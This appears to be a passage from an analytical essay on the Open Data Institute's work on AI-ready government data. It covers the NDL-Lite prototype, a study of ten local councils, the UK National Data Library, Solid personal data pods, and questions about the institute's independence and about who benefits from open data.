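According to the Open Data Institute's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library*, the prototype was not difficult to start, and the poor state of the source data was the larger obstacle. A search for crime statistics mostly found figures from single local authorities. One important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk had not been updated since 2018, and the team could not get the newer version through the Office for National Statistics API. AI agents often gave up on official data and searched the web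 instead.

Simperl regards this as a failure of public data, since the agents turned to less reliable sources. But an agent that skips crime figures from 2018 and uses newer ones from elsewhere may have chosen well. The statistics office's economic data also complicates the institute's emphasis on metadata. The data had no metadata attached, but the agents could still use it because the titles were clear and the tables were clean.

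NDL-Lite is more a demonstration than an experiment, since Simperl's article gives examples but no success rate. A report written in a minute may still be wrong. She also does not name the agents, so it is unclear whether newer ones would handle the same files better.

### Ten councils

For the institute's study of local councils, published in December 2025, Simperl and colleagues looked at ten cases in which councils or other local bodies were using or exploring AI, and assessed the data against the framework. Six cases drew on interviews and closed data, and four on open data. The study did not test any language models. Nortal, an Estonian technology company with a commercial interest in governments modernising their data, funded and co-wrote the study, and the institute kept editorial control.

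Nearly all the datasets were available through some kind of portal, but metadata was rare. Essex and its energy data provider used different codes for the same buildings, so the council struggled to link its power bills to other data. Lancashire's traffic cameras had an API, but council policy banned staff from using it, so they had to download files by hand. The London Fire Brigade's public record of every incident since 2009 did best, with more than 70 coded columns and a guide to each one. The brigade also held 37,000 free-text reports by fire investigators, which were far harder to use.

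The researchers chose the cases because they were interesting, so the cases cannot show how common these problems are. Some of the open datasets were also substitutes. For example, software that predicts rent arrears uses tenants' payment records, which are private, so the researchers assessed Leeds's public data on council house lettings instead. That assessment is some evidence of how Leeds publishes data, but very little evidence of whether an arrears tool would work.

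### Ready for what purpose?

An obvious objection to this approach is that a dataset may suit one AI use and be worthless for another. The councils' experience supports this. Dorset has long used a tool called Formulate to estimate what each adult's social care will cost, and it kept some personal details in the data because removing them would have made the estimates less accurate. Ealing removed addresses from the data for its own care forecasts, which made the forecasts less accurate. It dropped the tool within two years because of its cost and doubts about its accuracy. Protecting personal details is one of the framework's criteria, but in Ealing it made the data less useful for forecasting.

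Simperl accepts the objection. She said the question should be "ready for what purpose", and what would need to change (Horton 2025, *Local government data is not AI-ready by default, new report warns*). The council study therefore judged readiness separately for search, predictive machine learning and generative AI. Leeds's lettings data was strong for prediction but weak for a chatbot, which would need more context and a way to retrieve individual records. The three uses are alternatives, so a council that only wants to forecast its budget does not need to prepare its data for chatbots.

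This answer is sensible, but it makes the unqualified label "AI-ready" hard to defend. Three purposes are also still too few, since Dorset and Ealing both wanted to predict the cost of social care but made opposite choices about personal details. The government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* cite the institute's framework but also tie readiness to specific uses.

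Practitioners seem to use a simpler test. Sheridan, Schneider and Klein (2025), in *AI-Ready Data Pilot Project Report*, found that data scientists at an American national laboratory judged readiness by intuition and asked how fast they could get from raw data to a working system. The institute could measure something similar by giving one AI system the same task twice, first with a dataset as published and then with the improved version, and comparing the time taken and the errors. None of its four tests did this. The institute has good evidence that much government data is untidy, but much less on how far meeting its criteria would improve an AI system's answers.

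## How the institute tries to change policy and practice

Most of the untidy data the institute studies belongs to the government, so its research achieves little unless officials act on it. The National Data Library is the best test of whether they do. The institute began advising on the library before the government had worked out what it would be, and anyone can now inspect the result online.

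### An idea without a plan

The Labour Party promised the National Data Library in its 2024 manifesto, in a single sentence about bringing research programmes together and supporting public services. In *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, the journalist James O'Malley recalls spending about two years asking people connected with the science department what the phrase meant, and says nobody could tell him clearly.

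Later documents added more purposes. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) in Cambridge pointed out that the AI plan of January 2025 stressed giving private companies access to valuable public datasets, while a blueprint for digital government also called for public bodies to reuse each other's data. One design can hardly serve everybody, because a start-up wants a file it can download immediately, while a medical researcher who needs linked patient records wants a secure system and a quick decision on access.

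*The ODI's input to the AI Action Plan*, written while the government was still preparing the plan, asked for a data library that was AI-ready "from the outset". It proposed starting with good public data, cultural heritage collections and trusted research environments, which are secure systems where approved researchers analyse sensitive records without taking them away. Data would stay in many places, and the library would connect them. The institute also warned against picking the "shiniest" technology. Its later design paper, which did well in a competition run by the Wellcome Trust and the Economic and Social Research Council, recommended open standards such as Croissant.

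By 12 March 2025 the Open Data Institute had become less patient. In written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into the "digital centre of government", it complained that the government called the library a cornerstone but had no detailed plan for building or governing it. It also accused the government of a "retreat from open data leadership". It wanted a published specification with a timetable, and a permanent board of ministers, the national statistician, and representatives of industry and civil society organisations such as itself.

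### What the government built

The government announced more than £100m for the National Data Library in June 2025. That September the science department set up an expert advisory group for the library. In January 2026 officials launched five pilot projects in a progress update, *National Data Library* (2026). One is meant to identify households that need help with energy bills, and another to prepare legal data for AI systems.

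The library turned out to be more modest. In June 2026 the government gave the name National Data Library to data.gov.uk, the catalogue that Berners-Lee and Shadbolt had helped to create. Ian Murray, then the digital minister, told O'Malley that the library was "essentially the top skin for what we've already got", which he called "a bit of a mess".

Officials have since removed 60,818 broken links, cutting the share of links that were broken from over 30% to about 7%, Lanman and Panayotova report in *The National Data Library* (2026). The library links to data on other public bodies' websites and does not store it. By 19 October, officials had added more than 80 pages that introduce data on common topics, and the catalogue listed over 46,000 other datasets, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026). The culture department gave that answer because it had taken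 over the library from the science department.

The team set out its plans in *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026). Set beside the institute's main requests, they look like this:

| What the institute asked for | Where it stood in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| A library that is AI-ready from the outset | General guidance exists; AI features for the library are a long-term aim, not a commitment |
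| A detailed specification with a timetable | A public roadmap in three stages, without dates for future work |
| A permanent board with ministers and civil society | An advisory group without power to decide, which closed in September 2026 |
| Quality standards and metadata requirements | The team is improving metadata; imposing standards on departments is out of scope |
| A start with valuable data that carries little risk | Themed pages for widely used public datasets |
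| Open data as the default | The library covers open data; in June the minister had no rule yet for which data to sell |

### Advice taken, or merely shared

The institute had the most success with the first request in the table. The government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* cite its framework, so at least one team of officials read the work and used it. Officials also interviewed public bodies and other expert organisations, so the institute was one influence among several.

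The January update lists five outside bodies whose reports officials considered: the institute, Public Digital, the Startup Coalition, the Tony Blair Institute and the Wellcome Trust. This does not mean that officials followed the reports, and many organisations feel they helped shape the plan. DARE UK, which works on research with sensitive data, also says it supported the evidence gathering.

The advisers also drew on each other's work, which makes it harder to say whose ideas were whose. *Governing in the Age of AI* (Johnson and Refsum, 2025) set out a plan for the library on behalf of the Tony Blair Institute and The Entrepreneurs Network. The Open Data Institute said in *National Data Library* that it was pleased the plan had cited its work. About two weeks later, it cited the plan in its evidence to Parliament to support the permanent board. If ministers had created the board, both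 organisations could fairly have claimed credit.

The other matches have simpler explanations. Broken links were the biggest complaint from data.gov.uk users, so any competent team would have started there. Public datasets that are already open are also the easiest to list. The institute was right to recommend starting early with low-risk data, but officials hardly needed its advice to do so.

The government has mostly put off the institute's more distinctive proposals, in which its influence would be easiest to recognise. O'Malley particularly liked the idea that the library should prepare data for AI agents to find and use by themselves, but the roadmap leaves AI features until "Later". Nor does it mention Croissant, the metadata format that the institute helped to write. The institute had also helped to build Croissant into CKAN, the software that data.gov.uk runs on, but the library team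 found that collecting datasets automatically through CKAN limited the metadata it could gather. The team is now testing other methods, which may well produce the richer descriptions that the institute wants, though perhaps not in Croissant.

The larger obstacle is that the library's team can only persuade departments to publish better data. O'Malley asked Murray whether the team would have a stick to use on departments that publish data badly, and Murray replied that it was "more carrot than stick". O'Malley considers the lack of a stick perhaps the biggest missed opportunity of the launch. In the early 2010s the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's websites and online services, could block other departments' digital spending, so they had to follow its rules. When the institute built its prototype, it found that the Home Office had left an old crime dataset in the catalogue.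 In a case like that, the library's team can only ask for a new one.

The institute was more cautious about compulsion than O'Malley. It wanted metadata requirements, but told Parliament that overly prescriptive rules could hinder the people doing the work. It proposed that the government judge itself partly by whether public bodies were agreeing to share data more quickly. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked for a similar measure, the median time between a request for data and access to it. The minister answered that most of the library's data needs no approval, and that the government does not track the discussions when a publisher has to grant a licence. The government therefore has no figure for delays over restricted data, where delays are most likely.

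### A check from the Government Digital Service

The pilot on legal data is another test of the institute's influence, because officials there faced the same question that the institute's framework is meant to answer. They worked with the National Archives, which looks after legislation and case law, and finished the first phase in April 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) does not mention the institute. It describes an approach that starts with whether the organisation has the skills, leadership and culture to manage its data well.

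Their approach builds on a data maturity framework that the government published in 2023, two years before the institute's framework for AI-ready data. The two frameworks agree on much, including the need for clear responsibility, but the government's could not have drawn on the institute's later work. The institute is linked to the approach indirectly, because the next phase will use government guidance that cites it. Most of the institute's influence probably comes this way, through documents that other officials use without knowing or caring who shaped them.

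The legal data was already close to AI-ready. Officials tried connecting it to AI systems through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an AI application use outside databases and tools. They held an event for 40 lawyers, policymakers, data scientists and engineers. Early evidence suggested that the connection significantly improved the AI's answers, but the officials published no figures. Their work is still closer to the comparison missing from the institute's research, because they looked at how a change in access affects the answers.

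The officials concluded that technology is moving so fast that public bodies should avoid spending too much on solutions that may soon be replaced, which should make the institute slightly uncomfortable. They thought the best opportunity for government was in checking whether AI answers are trustworthy. The institute has a tool for this, CitizenQuery-UK, which tests chatbots' knowledge of public services. Officials may be more willing to adopt it than another metadata standard.

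### Data Foundations for AI

In September 2026 the institute took its argument to other governments by launching Data Foundations for AI in New York with the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network. The two organisations want to help governments prepare for AI in public services by improving their policies, technical systems and skills. They start from the institute's existing view that AI will disappoint without good data.

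The partnership gives the London-based institute contacts that would otherwise take years to build. In *Shaping Data and AI for Fair, Sustainable Progress* (2025), the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data thanks Ghana's statistical service, the Kenyan government, the UN's statistics division and the World Bank, among others, for their guidance. At the launch, Ghana's Government Statistician, Alhassan Iddrisu, urged the organisers to keep asking what better data would make possible, such as better health care or more secure food supplies.

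Other participants questioned the definition of a foundation, arguing that a country also needs ways for citizens, including marginalised communities, to influence how governments share and use data. The institute largely agreed in a blog post two weeks later, *The infrastructure we can’t afford to overlook in the race for AI*. It called the relationships and channels that allow this influence "community infrastructure", and said the remaining question was how explicitly to include them. But it added that consultation should not hold up every decision, that communities disagree among themselves, and that participation should enable action rather than inhibit it.

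The reply is reasonable but leaves out the hard case of a community that refuses. Suppose a health ministry wants to train a diagnostic system on clinic records, and the patients' representatives say no. If participation has to genuinely shape decisions, their refusal should affect the outcome, but if it must not inhibit action, the ministry can presumably go ahead. Giving communities a say is the whole purpose of Connected by Data, Tennison's campaign. In Data Foundations for AI it is a late addition, and the partners have not yet decided how much weight to give it.

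The institute could have made public involvement part of what it meant by foundations from the start. Eighteen months earlier, it had praised Camden Council's data charter to Parliament as a good example. Residents helped to write the charter, which guides how the London council collects, uses and shares data.

### Solid

Solid, Berners-Lee's technology for personal data stores, lets people control their own data by keeping it in a pod instead of in separate copies with every service they use. The institute was already Solid's steward by March 2025, when it recommended the technology to Parliament. The role suits the institute, which had spent several years working on how to share personal data while protecting people's privacy and their say in its use. In its submission on the AI plan, the institute described that work as a priority "besides AI".

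Suppose a travel app wants to check someone's vaccination record. The app first sends the person to log in with the service that verifies their identity. It then asks the pod for the record and includes proof of who is asking. The pod checks the permissions its owner has set, which can allow an app to read a file, add to it or change it, and refuses anything beyond them. The owner can withdraw permission later, which stops further access but doesn't erase a copy the app has already made.

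The Open Data Institute suggested two uses of Solid to Parliament. The government was planning a digital wallet for official documents, and with Solid people could keep verified credentials in their own data stores, called pods, and choose which ones to share. Patients with long-term conditions, who may deal with more than 40 services across nine organisations, could also use it to control who sees their data. The institute acknowledged that it was unclear whether a pod would need certification under the government's rules for digital identity services.

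An AI assistant would be another app that needs permission to read a person's pod. To arrange a hospital visit, it might need a calendar and an appointment letter, and the pod could share those two files while withholding the rest of the medical record. This is better than giving the assistant the password to a whole account, but the person must still trust the assistant, because the pod cannot control what happens to the letter once the assistant has read it.

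### Can a paid adviser be independent?

The institute's evidence to Parliament might also lead someone to doubt its independence, because it stood to gain from three of its suggestions, though all of them may be good advice. The institute recommended Solid in three places, offered its own training courses and skills framework as part of the answer to the civil service's shortage of data skills, and named itself as an example of the civil society groups that should sit on the library's board.

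The institute was open about this, describing itself as Solid's steward in the same document. It generally answers such concerns by pointing to its non-profit status, and it kept editorial control of the council study that Nortal paid for. These safeguards matter, but editorial control protects a report's conclusions better than it protects the choice of subject. A technology company that sells modernisation to governments is more likely to pay for a study of outdated data than for a study of whether modernisation is worth the cost.

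Government funding does not seem to have stopped the institute from criticising ministers. In one submission, it accused them of being vague about the library, funding and local councils. In early 2026 it complained again, in Computer Weekly's *2026 is the year we must get serious* (2026), that Britain underinvests in the skills and care that good data needs. A less obvious risk of bias is that nearly everything the institute sells depends on data needing more work, so it has little incentive to find out when existing data is good enough. Officials at the Government Digital Service, who had no courses to sell, reported that the National Archives was already nearly ready.

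### Who gains from AI-ready public data?

The institute complains that Common Crawl, a free archive of the web used by many AI developers, cannot reliably reach large amounts of government data. If the government fixes this, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will get better material at public expense. Under an open licence, the government cannot exclude them or charge them more.

The institute replies that people already ask chatbots about benefits and health, and a wrong answer can cost them money or do them worse harm, whoever owns the chatbot. It has also argued that wide access to data lets more companies compete in AI. Majithia adds that AI-ready data can help public bodies narrow the gap in digital skills with private firms. The argument about competition is plausible up to a point. A large company can pay engineers to clean up a messy spreadsheet, so clean data saves a small rival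 proportionately more. But clean data doesn't give the rival the large company's computing power or customers.

Whether access should be free depends on the data. For benefit rules or bus timetables, the case for free access is strong, because the state wants people to have the right information and one more reader costs it almost nothing. For NHS records, which could help a company build a valuable product, the public has good reason to ask for a fair return as well as strict safeguards. Murray wanted as much of the library as possible to be open, but also spoke of making money from some data. The institute has pressed ministers to say whether some users will pay. It called in Computer Weekly for a deliberate choice about which datasets are public goods and how to share their value, but did not propose how to decide which datasets qualify.
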